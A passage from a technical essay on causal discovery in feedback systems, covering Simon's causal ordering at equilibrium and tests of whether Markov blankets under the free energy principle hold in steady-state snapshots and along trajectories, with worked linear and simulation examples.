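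The bathtub works by the same mechanism as the controller. The water level is a running total of inflow minus outflow, so it can stop changing only when the two are equal. After a change in the drain, the outflow therefore has no lasting error. Kennaway nevertheless classes the bathtub with the ball in the bowl, as a passive system that lacks the near-zero lasting error of a control system. The bathtub would pass the Test for the Controlled Variable, with the outflow as the controlled variable and the pressure as the opposing output. Passing the test is evidence that a system accumulates errors, which it can do without being an agent.

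### Causal ordering

In 1953, the economist Herbert Simon published an algorithm for working out which variables determine which in a set of equations. It starts by treating the variables whose values come from outside the system as known. It then finds the smallest group of equations that contains exactly as many unknown variables as equations, solves it, and treats those variables as known too. It repeats this step until no equations are left. Whenever a group's equations contain a variable that was already known, the algorithm draws an arrow from that variable to the group.

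*Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (Blom, van Diepen and Mooij, 2020) applies this to the bathtub at equilibrium, where all rates of change are zero. The drain size and tap setting are set from outside the system.

| Step | Equation at equilibrium | Where it comes from | What it determines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | inflow = tap setting | The tap | Inflow |
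| 2 | outflow = inflow | The rate of change of the level | Outflow |
| 3 | outflow = c₅ · drain · pressure | The rate of change of the outflow | Pressure |
| 4 | pressure = g · c₃ · level | The rate of change of the pressure | Level |

Each of the last three equations determines a variable other than the one whose rate of change it came from. The equation for the level determines the outflow, the one for the outflow determines the pressure, and the one for the pressure determines the level.

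Blom and colleagues build two graphs from this result. The causal ordering graph groups each equation with the variable it determines. The Markov ordering graph leaves out the equations and keeps only the arrows between variables:

inflow → outflow → pressure → level, with drain → pressure

If the outside quantities and the constants are independent of one another, each d-separation in the Markov ordering graph implies a conditional independence at equilibrium. For example, the size of the drain is independent of the outflow, and independent of the level given the pressure.

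Denver Dash simulated bathtubs until they reached equilibrium and ran the PC algorithm on the data. The output matched the Markov ordering graph, and Dash interpreted it as a causal graph. That interpretation leads to wrong predictions about the effects of changing one of the mechanisms.

| Change | Prediction from reading the arrows as causes | What changes at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Rain falls into the tub, adding to the level | Level only | Outflow, pressure and level |
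| Gravity becomes weaker, reducing the pressure | Pressure and level | Level only |
| Dirt partly blocks the drain, reducing the outflow | Outflow, pressure and level | Pressure and level |

If rain adds one unit of water per second to an inflow of 5, the outflow must rise to 6 before the level stops changing. On the moon, the pressure would return to its old value and the water would be about six times as deep. The analyst gets the right answers from the causal ordering graph by starting from the equation that changed and following the arrows from its group. The Markov ordering graph doesn't show which equation belongs with which variable, so the analyst can't use it to find where to start.

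The bathtub also contains a deterministic relation that causes problems for independence tests, because the outflow exactly equals the inflow at equilibrium. The outflow is therefore independent of the pressure given the inflow, even though the Markov ordering graph has an arrow between outflow and pressure. This means the equilibrium distribution is not faithful to the graph, contrary to what Blom and colleagues write. An analyst with equilibrium data should drop either the inflow or the outflow before running PC.

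Applying the algorithm to Kennaway's controller gives another explanation of its correlations. At equilibrium, 0 = k(R − P) determines the perception, so P = R. Then P = O + D determines the output, so O = R − D. The disturbance now has an arrow to the output and none to the perception, the reverse of its direct links in the running system. These arrows match the simulation, where the disturbance had a correlation of −0.999 with the output and near zero with the perception.

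Desai and colleagues prove a general version for linear systems. Under integral control, the settled values of the regulated system and its inputs do not depend on the controller's gains, and the controller's running total comes last in the ordering. The result requires at least as many independent inputs as regulated variables, and it fails when the controller reaches its limits. For example, once a heater is at full power, the room's temperature depends on the weather again. An analyst should therefore keep data from periods when the heater was at its limit separate from the rest.

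### How a learned arrow can point the wrong way

Local causal discovery is a simple relative of the PC algorithm. It looks for three variables C, X and Y, where the analyst already knows that X does not cause C. If C and X are dependent, X and Y are dependent, and C is independent of Y given X, the algorithm infers that X causes Y.

Blom and Mooij tried this on a model of four proteins that pass signals inside cells. RAS activates RAF, RAF activates MEK and MEK activates ERK, while ERK inhibits the activation of RAS. They assumed that the reactions that activate and deactivate ERK are saturated, so that the rate of change of active ERK does not depend on how much there already is:

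d(ERK)/dt ≈ k · MEK − constant

Here k is the rate at which active MEK activates ERK. ERK is now a running total, like the water level, and its equation determines the settled value of MEK. MEK's equation then determines RAF, RAF's equation determines RAS, and RAS's equation determines ERK. This gives the Markov ordering graph MEK → RAF → RAS → ERK.

Suppose C records whether a cell received a drug that makes MEK less active by lowering k. In the model, reducing k from 1.1 to 1.0 raises the amount of activated MEK from about 0.76 to 0.84. C affects MEK, MEK and RAF are dependent, and C is independent of RAF given MEK, so local causal discovery infers that MEK causes RAF. But RAF directly activates MEK, so a graph with an arrow from MEK to RAF reverses the direct effect. MEK influences RAF only indirectly, around the loop through ERK and RAS.

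Blom and Mooij checked the model's predictions by running it to equilibrium 500 times with varying inputs. The external signal had correlations of 0.02 to 0.03 with RAS, RAF and MEK, but 0.78 with ERK. Every test with at most one conditioning variable gave the predicted result at a significance threshold of 0.01. With larger conditioning sets, 500 runs were too few to detect all the predicted dependences. In another 500 runs, they varied k and searched for the patterns that local causal discovery uses. They found the ones the model predicted, including the reversed arrow, and no others. They also had to vary a second constant, because k alone would have determined MEK exactly.

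The evidence from real cells is weaker. Blom and Mooij used a well-known 2005 dataset of single-cell protein measurements from Karen Sachs and colleagues. Researchers often test causal discovery algorithms on it, treating RAF → MEK → ERK as part of the correct answer. That chain predicts that a drug that blocks MEK's activity should affect only ERK. In the data, active RAF and MEK rose and active ERK fell, as the adaptive model predicts. This supports feedback from ERK, but it is little evidence for perfect adaptation, because ordinary negative feedback would produce the same changes.

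The reversed arrow did not appear in the data. Local causal discovery requires the drug to be independent of RAF given MEK, and the test rejected this (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸). The dependence between the drug and MEK given RAF was far stronger (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁶⁷), which would fit a system that adapts almost perfectly, but Blom and Mooij acknowledge that strictly no conclusion follows. Both models also predict that MEK and ERK are dependent, but the data showed no sign of this (p = 0.35), possibly because the experimenters measured the cells too late to see ERK's response. The simulations show that perfect adaptation can reverse an arrow, but whether it has done so in real protein data remains open.

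### Choosing what to measure

An analyst who has only data taken at equilibrium should not expect a better algorithm to solve these problems. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) points out that systems with different dynamics can have the same equilibrium distribution. In the bathtub, c₁, c₂ and c₄ determine how quickly the water responds, but not where it settles. The analyst needs to record the transient response, write down the equations, or intervene.

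Recording the transient is the most direct option when the system is fast to measure and easy to disturb. The recording should start before the disturbance and include several samples within the settling time. Steele and colleagues suggest checking whether the original system could have followed the trajectory seen after an intervention from a different starting point or time. If so, the intervention changed only the system's state. If not, it changed the dynamics. For example, shrinking a tumour once changes its state, while lowering the maximum size it can reach changes its dynamics. Two measurements at fixed times, one before treatment and one after, may not be enough to distinguish these changes.

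Modelling the equations works well for simulations and engineered systems, whose mechanisms are already known. Causal ordering then gives the effects of changing any mechanism without a simulation, and Desai and colleagues note that fast versions of the algorithm can handle thousands of variables. But the algorithm looks only at which variables appear in which equations, so the analyst has to check several things separately:

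- **The outside variables.** If the only equation is that a thermometer's reading equals the room's temperature, nothing in it shows which causes which. The analyst has to supply that knowledge by deciding which variable comes from outside.
- **The form of the equations.** Blom and Mooij describe an enzyme reaction whose product adapts perfectly to a change in one reaction rate. The algorithm misses this until the analyst adds two of the equations together, which removes that rate from the result.
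- **Stability.** Desai and colleagues simulate an undamped pair of variables in which one swings between 0 and 1 indefinitely. Its average tends to the equilibrium value of 0.5, so long-run averages agree with the equilibrium model even though the system never settles.

An analyst who doesn't know the equations can estimate them from a long time series. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) develops a method for vector autoregressive models, which predict each variable from recent values of all of them. If the fitted model is stable, the method converts it into a causal equilibrium model that gives the long-run effects of interventions. The sampling interval still matters, because a model fitted to samples taken after each transient has finished cannot recover what happened during it.

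Intervening is the best choice when the equations are uncertain, and it can be done while the system runs. Desai and colleagues simulate two variables disturbed by random noise, in which X raises Y and Y lowers X twice as strongly. Holding X one unit higher would eventually raise Y by one unit. Regressing Y on X in ordinary operating data gives −0.125, which has the wrong sign. Adding a known random signal to X and using only the variation that comes from it gives an estimate of 0.990.

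Adding a signal in this way leaves the feedback loop intact, whereas holding a variable fixed replaces one of the loop's equations. Steele and colleagues summarise later work by Weinberger showing that a system can reach different equilibria, with different causal orderings, depending on whether an experimenter holds a variable fixed or lets it settle. Holding a variable fixed can even remove the equilibrium. If water flows into the bathtub at 5 units per second and a device holds the total outflow at 4, the water rises until the tub overflows. If a pump instead removes 1 unit per second while the drain stays open, the tub settles with 4 units per second leaving through the drain. An analyst should therefore report how an intervention was carried out as well as which variable it targeted.

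## Testing for a boundary in a steady state

Unlike the bathtub, a living cell keeps changing as its molecules move and react, but the probability of finding it in any given condition may stay the same for hours. Analysts who study such a steady state usually use snapshots that each record every variable at one moment. They ask whether the inside and outside are independent given the boundary variables in the same snapshot. The best-known argument that they should be independent comes from Karl Friston's free energy principle.

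### What the free energy principle claims about boundaries

The principle divides a system's variables, which its literature calls states, into four groups. External states belong to the environment and internal states to the organism. Sensory and active states lie between them and make up the blanket. Internal states do not directly influence sensory states, and external states do not directly influence active states. Sensory and active states correspond roughly to the passive and active parts of Critch's boundary. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025), a review, gives an example from vision: an object's position is an external state, the light on the retina is part of the blanket, and activity in the visual cortex is an internal state.

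The free energy principle describes the internal states as inferring the external ones. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) explains that this description presupposes a boundary, and that the boundary claim has two parts. The first, known as sparse coupling, is about mechanisms, and says that internal and external states do not directly influence each other. The second is about the steady-state density, the probability distribution over snapshots of the system, and says that internal and external states are independent given the sensory and active states.

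Friston's early papers treated the second part as a consequence of the first. The Markov condition makes every cut of a causal graph a statistical blanket, but it doesn't justify this inference, because the boundary's present values are not a cut. A snapshot of a system with feedback shows only one moment of a causal graph unrolled over time, and some outside influence may have crossed the boundary earlier.

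### Why detailed balance gives a blanket

Let x be the internal variables, b the blanket (sensory and active together) and y the external variables. Suppose that each variable moves downhill on an energy surface E(x, b, y) while independent noise of equal strength shakes it. The force on x is −∂E/∂x. If y has no direct influence on x, this force is the same for every value of y, so no term of E can contain both x and y. The energy then splits in two:

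E(x, b, y) = E_int(x, b) + E_ext(b, y)

Such a system settles into thermodynamic equilibrium, where the probability of a state is proportional to exp(−βE) and β is the inverse temperature. Because E is a sum, exp(−βE) is a product of exponentials. Once b is known, one factor depends only on x and the other only on y, so x and y are independent. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, 2022) gives this argument for any sparsely coupled system with detailed balance.

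Detailed balance means that a film of the system would look the same played backwards. No organism satisfies this condition, since organisms take in food and give off heat and waste. The free energy principle therefore concerns non-equilibrium steady states, where the argument no longer works.

### What solenoidal flow changes

Away from equilibrium, the average motion of a noisy system has two parts. In the simplest case, with z standing for all the variables together,

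f(z) = (Q − Γ) ∇ℑ(z)

Here ℑ(z) = −log p(z) is the surprisal, which is high for improbable states, and Γ is half the covariance of the noise. The Γ term pushes the system towards more probable states. Q is an antisymmetric matrix, and its term, the solenoidal flow, carries the system around contours of equal probability. This circulation leaves the steady-state density unchanged but breaks detailed balance because it has a direction.

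A linear system with three variables shows the effect on a blanket. Each variable decays at rate 1 and receives its own noise, with covariance 2I, so Γ is the identity matrix. If J is the matrix of influences, the steady state is Gaussian and its covariance Σ satisfies

JΣ + ΣJᵀ + 2I = 0

In a Gaussian distribution, x and y are independent given b exactly when the x–y entry of the inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ is zero.

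In the first case, x and b influence each other with strength 0.5, as do b and y. J is then symmetric, and the solution is Σ⁻¹ = −J. The x–y entry of Σ⁻¹ is zero because x and y have no direct link, so the blanket is exact.

Now let influence run one way, y → b → x, with strength 2:

dy/dt = −y + noise,  db/dt = −b + 2y + noise,  dx/dt = −x + 2b + noise

The variances of y, b and x are 1, 3 and 9. The covariance is 1 between b and y, 4 between x and b, and 1 between x and y. Given b, the covariance of x and y is therefore

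1 − (4 × 1)/3 = −1/3

Dividing the conditional covariance by the product of the conditional standard deviations gives a partial correlation of about −0.21. So x and y are dependent given b, although they are connected only through b.

The negative sign comes from the delay at each step. For a given value of b, a high y means that b has probably been rising, so it was lower a moment ago. Because x responds to earlier values of b, x is probably low. The present value of b does not contain this information about its past.

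Because of solenoidal flow, the mechanisms alone don't reveal the conditional dependence between x and y. In this example, the x–y entry of Q is 1, so x responds to the slope of the surprisal in the y direction. The direct influence of y on x is the sum of −1/7, −10/7 and 11/7, which is zero. The first term comes from the x–y entry of Σ⁻¹, which is 1/7. If Q were zero, only that term would remain, so y would have no direct influence on x only if that entry were zero.

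| Influences | Strength | Partial correlation of x and y given b |
|---|---|---|
| x ↔ b ↔ y | 0.5 in each direction | 0 |
| y → b → x | 0.5 | −0.003 |
| y → b → x | 2 | −0.21 |
| x ← b → y | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| x ← b → y | 2 | 0.50 |

The size of the leak depends heavily on the arrangement. About 90 independent snapshots would put the value of −0.21 two standard errors from zero, but reaching that threshold for the weak one-way chain would take more than 300,000. An analyst with a few thousand snapshots would conclude that the weak chain has a blanket.

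In the symmetric chain, the present x and y are independent given the present b only because the influences in the two directions are exactly equal. The causal graph unrolled over time does not imply this independence, since paths connect x and y through earlier values of b, and conditioning on the present b does not block them. The equilibrium blanket therefore violates faithfulness. Equilibrium physics guarantees the equality, much as a controller produces the cancellations in its own data.

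### How often sparse coupling fails to give a blanket

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, proved that a lack of direct influence between external and internal variables does not imply that they are independent given the blanket, or vice versa. Their counterexamples are linear systems with one external, one sensory, one active and one internal variable. In the first, the external and internal variables do not directly influence each other, and every nonzero influence between different variables has strength −2/3. But the external and internal variables still have a partial correlation of 0.15 given the other two. In the second, the external and internal variables directly influence each other with a strength of about −0.08, yet they are exactly independent given the blanket. A snapshot test can therefore fail a system with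 no direct link and pass one with a direct link in both directions.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined how common such failures are when coupling is weak. They found that sparse coupling gives a blanket to a first approximation. At the next order, each blanket variable that drives both the inside and the outside contributes a leak proportional to the product of the two coupling strengths. These contributions can cancel, but only for particular combinations of parameters. Loops in which influence runs only one way (from external to sensory to internal to active and back to external) avoid the leak at this order, but generally not when coupling is strong. In the table, likewise, the weak one-way chain leaks far less than the weak fork.

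*Conditional Independence in Stationary Diffusions* (Boege, Drton and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general result that also covers nonlinear systems. It characterises every independence that a graph of influences guarantees in the steady state, assuming that each variable receives its own independent noise. Two variables are guaranteed to be independent if they have no common ancestor in the graph, where each variable counts as its own ancestor. Every guaranteed conditional independence follows from independences of this kind. In the chain y → b → x, y is an ancestor of all three variables, so no independence is guaranteed. The same is true of an organism that senses and acts on its environment, because every variable in the loop eventually influences every other, and adding variables to the blanket does not create a guaranteed independence.

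The theorem shows that a blanket is not guaranteed, so particular systems such as the symmetric chain can still have one. But an analyst who knows only which variables influence which has no reason to expect one.

*Non-parametric recovery of causal diffusion mechanisms from steady-state observations* (2026) notes that a steady-state distribution generally does not satisfy the Markov condition for the graph of the system's influences. It also reports that in linear systems without feedback, the steady state can distinguish graphs that ordinary independence tests cannot. The chain and the fork in the table, for example, leave partial correlations of opposite sign. *Identifiability from Stationary Covariance in Linear SDEs with Reciprocal Interactions* (2026) applies Boege and colleagues' theorem to systems with mutual influence and hidden variables, using a guaranteed independence to remove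 a hidden cause from the calculation. Someone with snapshots of a roughly linear system may therefore learn more by fitting influences to the whole covariance matrix than by looking for zeros in its inverse.

### Two tests outside the linear case

Defenders of the principle objected that linear systems are poor models of living ones. Aguilera and colleagues (2022) therefore tested two standard nonlinear models, each with six sparsely coupled variables.

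The first is a pair of Lorenz systems with three variables each. They influence each other only through one variable in each system, b₁ and b₂, which together form the proposed blanket. Friston, Conor Heins and others had earlier reported a blanket in a Gaussian approximation of this model's steady-state density, but did not claim that the true density had one. Aguilera and colleagues, including Heins, ran ten million simulations from random starting points and estimated the conditional mutual information from a histogram. It was clearly above zero for the coupled pair and close to zero for an uncoupled pair.

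With 25 bins for each of six variables, the histogram has 25⁶, or about 244 million, cells, so ten million samples can occupy at most about 4% of them. When most cells hold one sample or none, the estimate makes variables look more dependent than they are, because each isolated sample seems to tie one value of x to one value of y. The uncoupled pair is only a partial check on this bias. An uncoupled Lorenz system stays close to an almost two-dimensional surface, but coupling may spread the trajectories over many more cells and so increase the bias.

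The other weakness is that the simulated equations contain no noise. They steadily shrink any volume of starting states, and the trajectories settle onto a set with no six-dimensional volume. The reported value may therefore partly reflect the choice of 25 bins, since the estimate for any deterministic relation between continuous variables depends on how finely the analyst rounds them.

A better control would shuffle y among samples that share a blanket cell. This removes any real dependence given b, to within the width of a cell, but keeps most of the sampling bias. Repeating the comparison at several bin widths would show whether the result depends on bin width. Without these checks, the Lorenz result is good evidence that a Gaussian approximation can't establish a blanket, but weaker evidence about the size of the leak.

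The second test avoids both problems. A kinetic Ising model consists of binary variables (spins), each of which tends to align with a weighted sum of the others. Six spins have only 64 joint states, so Aguilera and colleagues could calculate the steady state exactly. When the couplings between spins were symmetric, the system had detailed balance and the conditional mutual information was zero. They then drew 10,000 random sets of asymmetric couplings and used entropy production to measure how far each system was from equilibrium. Entropy production is zero when forward and reversed trajectories are equally likely, and it grows as they become easier to tell apart.

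The conditional mutual information rose with entropy production, most steeply near the transition between ordered and disordered behaviour, where spins influence each other most widely. This is the clearest evidence that leaving equilibrium tends to destroy the blanket, at least in small systems.

### Restricting the solenoidal flow

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) replied to Biehl and colleagues in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*. They agreed that sparse coupling does not generally imply a blanket, but said that the principle applies only to systems that have both. To describe such systems, they proposed ruling out solenoidal coupling between the external and sensory states on one side and the active and internal states on the other. They still allowed circulation within each side, for example in the neural circuits that generate the rhythm of breathing.

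For linear systems, this restriction works because it makes the influence of the internal states on the external and sensory states equal to an invertible matrix times the corresponding block of Σ⁻¹. If that influence is zero, the block is also zero and the blanket is exact. A system can therefore be far from equilibrium and still have a blanket, provided that the circulation stays on one side.

The restriction is demanding, however. With one variable of each kind and unit noise, sparse coupling leaves 12 free coefficients, including the four decay rates. The restriction imposes three exact equalities on them, so only nine can vary independently. One equality requires the sensory and active variables to influence each other equally strongly. Aguilera and colleagues found that, to a first approximation, weakly coupled systems meet the restriction only if active states have no direct influence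 on external states and sensory states have none on internal states, although these influences are the reason the states are called active and sensory.

Biehl and colleagues proved an exact version of this for a stricter restriction that Friston had used elsewhere. It allows solenoidal coupling between groups only if the groups are the sensory and active states. The four groups then form a chain in which sensory states influence internal states only through active states. Friston and colleagues accept this arrangement and suggest it may be common in systems with short-range coupling. Their example is a cell whose surface covers the actin filaments that move it. This may describe some cells fairly, but someone would still have to show that the required symmetries hold.

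The reply also doesn't save an analyst any work, because calculating Q requires the steady-state density, and anyone who has the density can test for the blanket directly.

### Counting on high dimension

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agree with the critics that missing influences have no simple relationship to conditional independence. They derive an exact condition for linear systems. If the internal variable does not directly influence the external one, the two are independent given all the rest when this sum is zero:

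Σᵢ Q(external, i) × Σ⁻¹(i, internal)

The first symbol in the sum denotes addition, not the covariance, and the sum runs over every variable i other than the external one. In the one-way chain of strength 2, the sum is 3/7 − 2/7 = 1/7, which is not zero, so there is no blanket. Heins and Da Costa argue that when interactions are local, most entries of Q and Σ⁻¹ should be zero. In a large system, the nonzero entries of the two lists would then rarely fall in the same positions, and the sum would almost always be zero. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) goes further and describes blankets as rare in small systems but ubiquitous in large ones.

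This argument assumes much of its conclusion. The zeros of Σ⁻¹ are conditional independences, so assuming that most of its entries are zero means assuming that most pairs of variables are independent given the rest. Local mechanisms do not guarantee these zeros, since the one-way chain is local and its Σ⁻¹ has none. Heins and Da Costa acknowledge that the assumption depends on prior beliefs about real systems.

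A blanket also requires every internal variable to be conditionally independent of every external variable, given the blanket variables, and the number of pairs grows quickly. With 1,000 variables on each side, there are a million pairs. If each pair has a 99.9% chance of being conditionally independent, about 1,000 pairs will still fail on average.

*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (Pearson, October 2026) reports a test on a much larger system, the Gray–Scott model, which describes two chemicals that react and diffuse. One, the activator, forms round spots that consume the other, grow, divide, compete and die. Pearson simulated the model on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 points, so each snapshot contains about two million numbers. Points influence each other through diffusion.

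Pearson used the mean activator level in a spot's core as the internal variable, the mean level in a ring just outside the spot as the external variable, and the net flow of both chemicals across the spot's edge as the blanket. Across 96,315 observations of spots, conditioning on the flow removed about 38% of the linear shared variance between inside and outside. But it increased their total dependence, which includes nonlinear dependence, from 0.11 to 0.19 bits (converted from natural-log units).

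Pearson attributes the rise to a collider. Diffusion across an edge depends on the difference in concentration between the two sides, so inside and outside both affect the flow. When Pearson conditioned on the concentrations at the edge instead, the dependence fell by only about a fifth.

Pearson also ran a control that the Lorenz study lacked, shuffling external values among spots with similar flows. The observed dependence was at least 21 standard deviations above the dependence in the shuffled data. On 48 artificial datasets in which inside and outside were independent given the flow, the procedure produced false alarms at about the expected rate.

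This counts against the idea that size alone produces a blanket at an organism's edge, but it does not refute Heins and Da Costa, because their derivation assumes noise and the Gray–Scott equations contain none. The test also used averages instead of the complete field. Averaging the inside and outside can't create a leak that the full variables lack, but a fuller description of the edge might screen them from each other better than two flows or two concentrations do.

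### Settling for an approximate blanket

If exact Markov blankets are rare, approximate ones might be enough. Dalton Sakthivadivel has developed this idea in his work on "weak Markov blankets". In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), he accepts the critics' mathematics and recommends moving from states to trajectories. That version of the principle needs its own tests.

An approximate blanket describes some systems reasonably well. The weak one-way chain, for example, has a partial correlation of −0.003, which is small enough to ignore in most applications. However, approximate blankets may be so common that finding one is little help in locating where an organism ends.

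Pearson tested this by widening the blanket from the flow at the spot's edge to include summaries of both chemicals in a surrounding band, then measuring the dependence between the spot and the field beyond the band. As a control, Pearson ran the same analysis on discs of equal size placed where there was no spot.

| Width of the band in grid points | Dependence for spots, in bits | Dependence for empty discs, in bits |
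|---|---|---|
| 0 (flow only) | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.05 | About 0 |
| 24 | About 0 | About 0 |

A spot's radius is about 21 grid points, so a band roughly one radius thick is a very good approximate blanket. The empty discs also have approximate blankets, which are thinner. Short-range influence produces the screening whether or not there is an organism inside, as it does for the empty patches that satisfy Critch's definition. The only sign of the organism in these data is that dependence extends somewhat further around a spot than around an empty disc.

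An analyst who uses an approximate Markov blanket as evidence of a boundary should set a threshold in advance and run the same test on regions that contain no candidate agent.

### Whose variables?

All these tests take the list of variables as given, so they face Bruineberg and colleagues' objection that a blanket belongs to the modeller's map and not to the territory. The one-way chain shows how much depends on the map. Suppose an analyst records w = b − y/3 in place of b, perhaps because the boundary sensor also picks up some of the environment with the opposite sign. The covariance of x with w is 11/3, that of y with w is 2/3, and the variance of w is 22/9. Given w, the covariance of x and y is

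1 − (11/3 × 2/3)/(22/9) = 0

The leak has gone, although nothing in the system has changed. The new description has a perfect statistical blanket but no longer has sparse coupling. Substituting b = w + y/3 into the equation for x gives

dx/dt = −x + 2w + (2/3)y + noise

so y now influences x directly. The original variables have the right mechanisms and no blanket, while the new ones have a blanket and a direct influence across it.

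A good reason to treat b as the natural variable is that it belongs to a separate physical part, such as a membrane, while w mixes the boundary with the environment. But this reason comes from knowledge of the parts and how they work. We can't get it from the steady-state density, which describes both sets of variables equally well.

Blanket tests can still be informative despite the objection. Once someone has fixed the variables and their grouping, independence in the steady state is a definite claim that data can contradict, as Pearson's did. Switching afterwards to whichever variable looked best would have made the claim almost impossible to refute, so Pearson kept the flow as the main blanket variable even after the edge concentrations had performed better.

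## Testing for a boundary along trajectories

Snapshot tests fail partly because a boundary's present state leaves out what has already crossed it. Suppose a light outside a cell is either permanently on or off, with equal probability. The cell's receptor registers the light once, the interior stores the result, and the receptor resets to 0. From then on, the receptor's state carries no information about the light, but the interior and the light still share 1 bit. A snapshot test therefore finds a leak, although everything the interior stores came through the receptor.

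Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Causal blankets*, state the objection in general form. If the boundary's present state screened off the interior from the environment, the interior could contain no more information about the environment than the boundary's present state contains about the interior. This limit would rule out ordinary memories, which an agent can keep without currently sensing or doing anything related to them.

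The proposed remedy is to condition on the boundary's trajectory. In *Embracing sensorimotor history*, Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) argue that there is rarely reason to expect the interior and exterior to be independent given the present sensory and active states, but that under mild assumptions they are independent given the whole past of those states. In the example, the receptor's trajectory includes the moment it registered the light, so an observer who knows that trajectory learns nothing more about the light from the interior.

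The remedy also works for the one-way chain y → b → x from the previous section. There, x depended on earlier values of b that could not be determined from its present value. Given all those values, the only remaining uncertainty about x comes from its own noise, which is unrelated to y.

### When both sides drive the boundary

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, make a more general claim. They write s for the environment, b for the boundary and z for the interior:

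ds/dt = f_s(s, b) + noise

db/dt = f_b(s, b, z) + noise

dz/dt = f_z(b, z) + noise

Because the noise terms are independent and s and z never influence each other directly, Beck and Ramstead conclude that the trajectories of s and z are independent given the trajectory of b. Their intuition is that an observed boundary acts as a "known driving force to two independent subsystems".

This does not follow, because in the second equation both sides influence the boundary. In a discrete-time version, let s and z be independent fair coins, each tossed once, and let b = s XOR z from the first step onwards. The trajectory of b reveals whether the coins match, so once it is known, each coin determines the other. Conditioning on the trajectory therefore creates 1 bit of dependence, because the boundary is a collider, and a longer recording does not remove it.

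The intuition that b separates s from z would be right if an experimenter set every value of b from outside. Then b would carry no information about s or z, and the two would evolve separately. But when s and z drive b, its movements are evidence about both. For this reason, the Markov blanket of a variable in a causal graph includes the other parents of its children. In the graph unrolled over time, b is a child of both s and z, so s belongs in the blanket of z.

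Ordinary linear systems fail in the same way. The symmetric chain x ↔ b ↔ y with strength 0.5 had an exact snapshot blanket. Its boundary b changes at a rate that depends on x + y, so a long recording of b is also a noisy recording of that sum. Conditioning on the recording instead of only the present value of b reduces the variance of x + y from 2 to about 1.80. The recording contains no information about x − y, whose variance stays at 2. The covariance of x and y is a quarter of the difference between these variances, or −0.05, so x and y are dependent given the recording.

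| Influences | Partial correlation of x and y given the present b | Given the trajectory of b up to the present |
|---|---|---|
| y → b → x, strength 2 | −0.21 | 0 |
| x ← b → y, strength 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| x ↔ b ↔ y, strength 0.5 | 0 | −0.05 |

The snapshot and trajectory tests disagree in all three cases, and either test can find a Markov blanket where the other finds none.

Both sides of a physical boundary often affect it. For example, the flow across the edge of a Gray–Scott spot depends on both the inside and the outside of the spot. Pearson sorted about 567,000 observations of spots into 20 groups with similar flows, and in 17 of them the inside and outside were more dependent than in the whole population. Pearson acknowledges that the study tests a single instant, whereas a blanket may more naturally involve the past. Recording the flow over time would help account for memory, but every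 recorded value would still be a collider, meaning that both sides influence it.

### Separate sensory and active parts

The argument does work if no boundary variable responds directly to both sides. Suppose b consists of a sensory part o, which z does not directly influence, and an active part a, which s does not directly influence. The probability of a trajectory is then the probability of its starting state multiplied, at every step, by

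p(s′ | s, b) p(o′ | s, b) × p(a′ | b, z) p(z′ | b, z)

where a prime marks the next step. Once the trajectory of b is known, the two factors on the left depend only on the environment and the two on the right only on the interior. The trajectories of s and z are therefore independent given the boundary's trajectory and the starting state. With a shared boundary, a single factor p(b′ | s, b, z) replaces the middle two, and in general it doesn't split.

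Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, reach this conclusion from equations with separate sensory and active parts. The conclusion is correct, but one of their arguments does not establish it. They argue that the internal path adds no information about the external path because neither side influences the other's flow (its average motion). With the XOR boundary, neither side influences the other's flow, but the internal path does add information.

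*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) gives a better reason: no variable's flow depends on both internal and external states. But the paper's formula states a weaker condition, that the mixed second derivative of the flow is zero. The symmetric chain meets this condition because x and y are only added together in the equation for b. However, the probability of a path depends on the squared deviation from the expected motion, and squaring a sum that contains x and y produces an xy term.

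An analyst who has the equations can check the condition by listing the inputs of each boundary variable. If a variable has inputs from both sides, a thicker boundary may help. For example, on a grid whose cells respond only to their nearest neighbours, a ring one cell thick has inputs from both sides. The double ring that satisfied Critch's per-step definition avoids this because each layer has inputs from only one side.

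A double ring around an empty patch also passes this test, so a trajectory blanket can't show where an agent is. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) use this kind of blanket, with separate sensory and active parts, in their roadmap for aligned AI, *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*. They note that modellers in their field typically draw the boundary around an agent's brain and treat its body as part of the environment, whereas most reinforcement learning schemes draw it elsewhere.

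### Starting states and the deterministic limit

The argument also requires independent noise on the two sides. For example, if changes in room temperature disturb both the inside and the outside of a cell, the two can remain dependent even when the analyst knows the membrane's full history. The model then has to include the temperature.

Starting states matter for a similar reason. Friston and colleagues either condition on them or draw them from a steady state in which inside and outside are independent given the boundary. The second option brings back the restrictions on solenoidal flow from the previous section. In a noisy system whose dependence on its past gradually fades, the starting state matters less as the recording gets longer.

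Conditioning on a deterministic system's starting state would make the test trivial, so the analyst has to leave that state uncertain. The separation then depends on assuming that the interior and the environment start out independent given the boundary's starting state.

A simulation can easily violate this assumption. If a programmer uses the same random seed to initialise an agent's memory and its surroundings, the two may share information that never crossed the boundary. Initialising the two sides from independent seeds avoids this problem.

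Independent starting states do not guarantee conditional independence when the interior and environment both drive the boundary. In the three-bit system from the section on factored spaces, the interior and environment had 1 bit of mutual information given the boundary's value at step 1. The boundary keeps that value at every later step, so conditioning on the rest of its trajectory as well does not remove the dependence.

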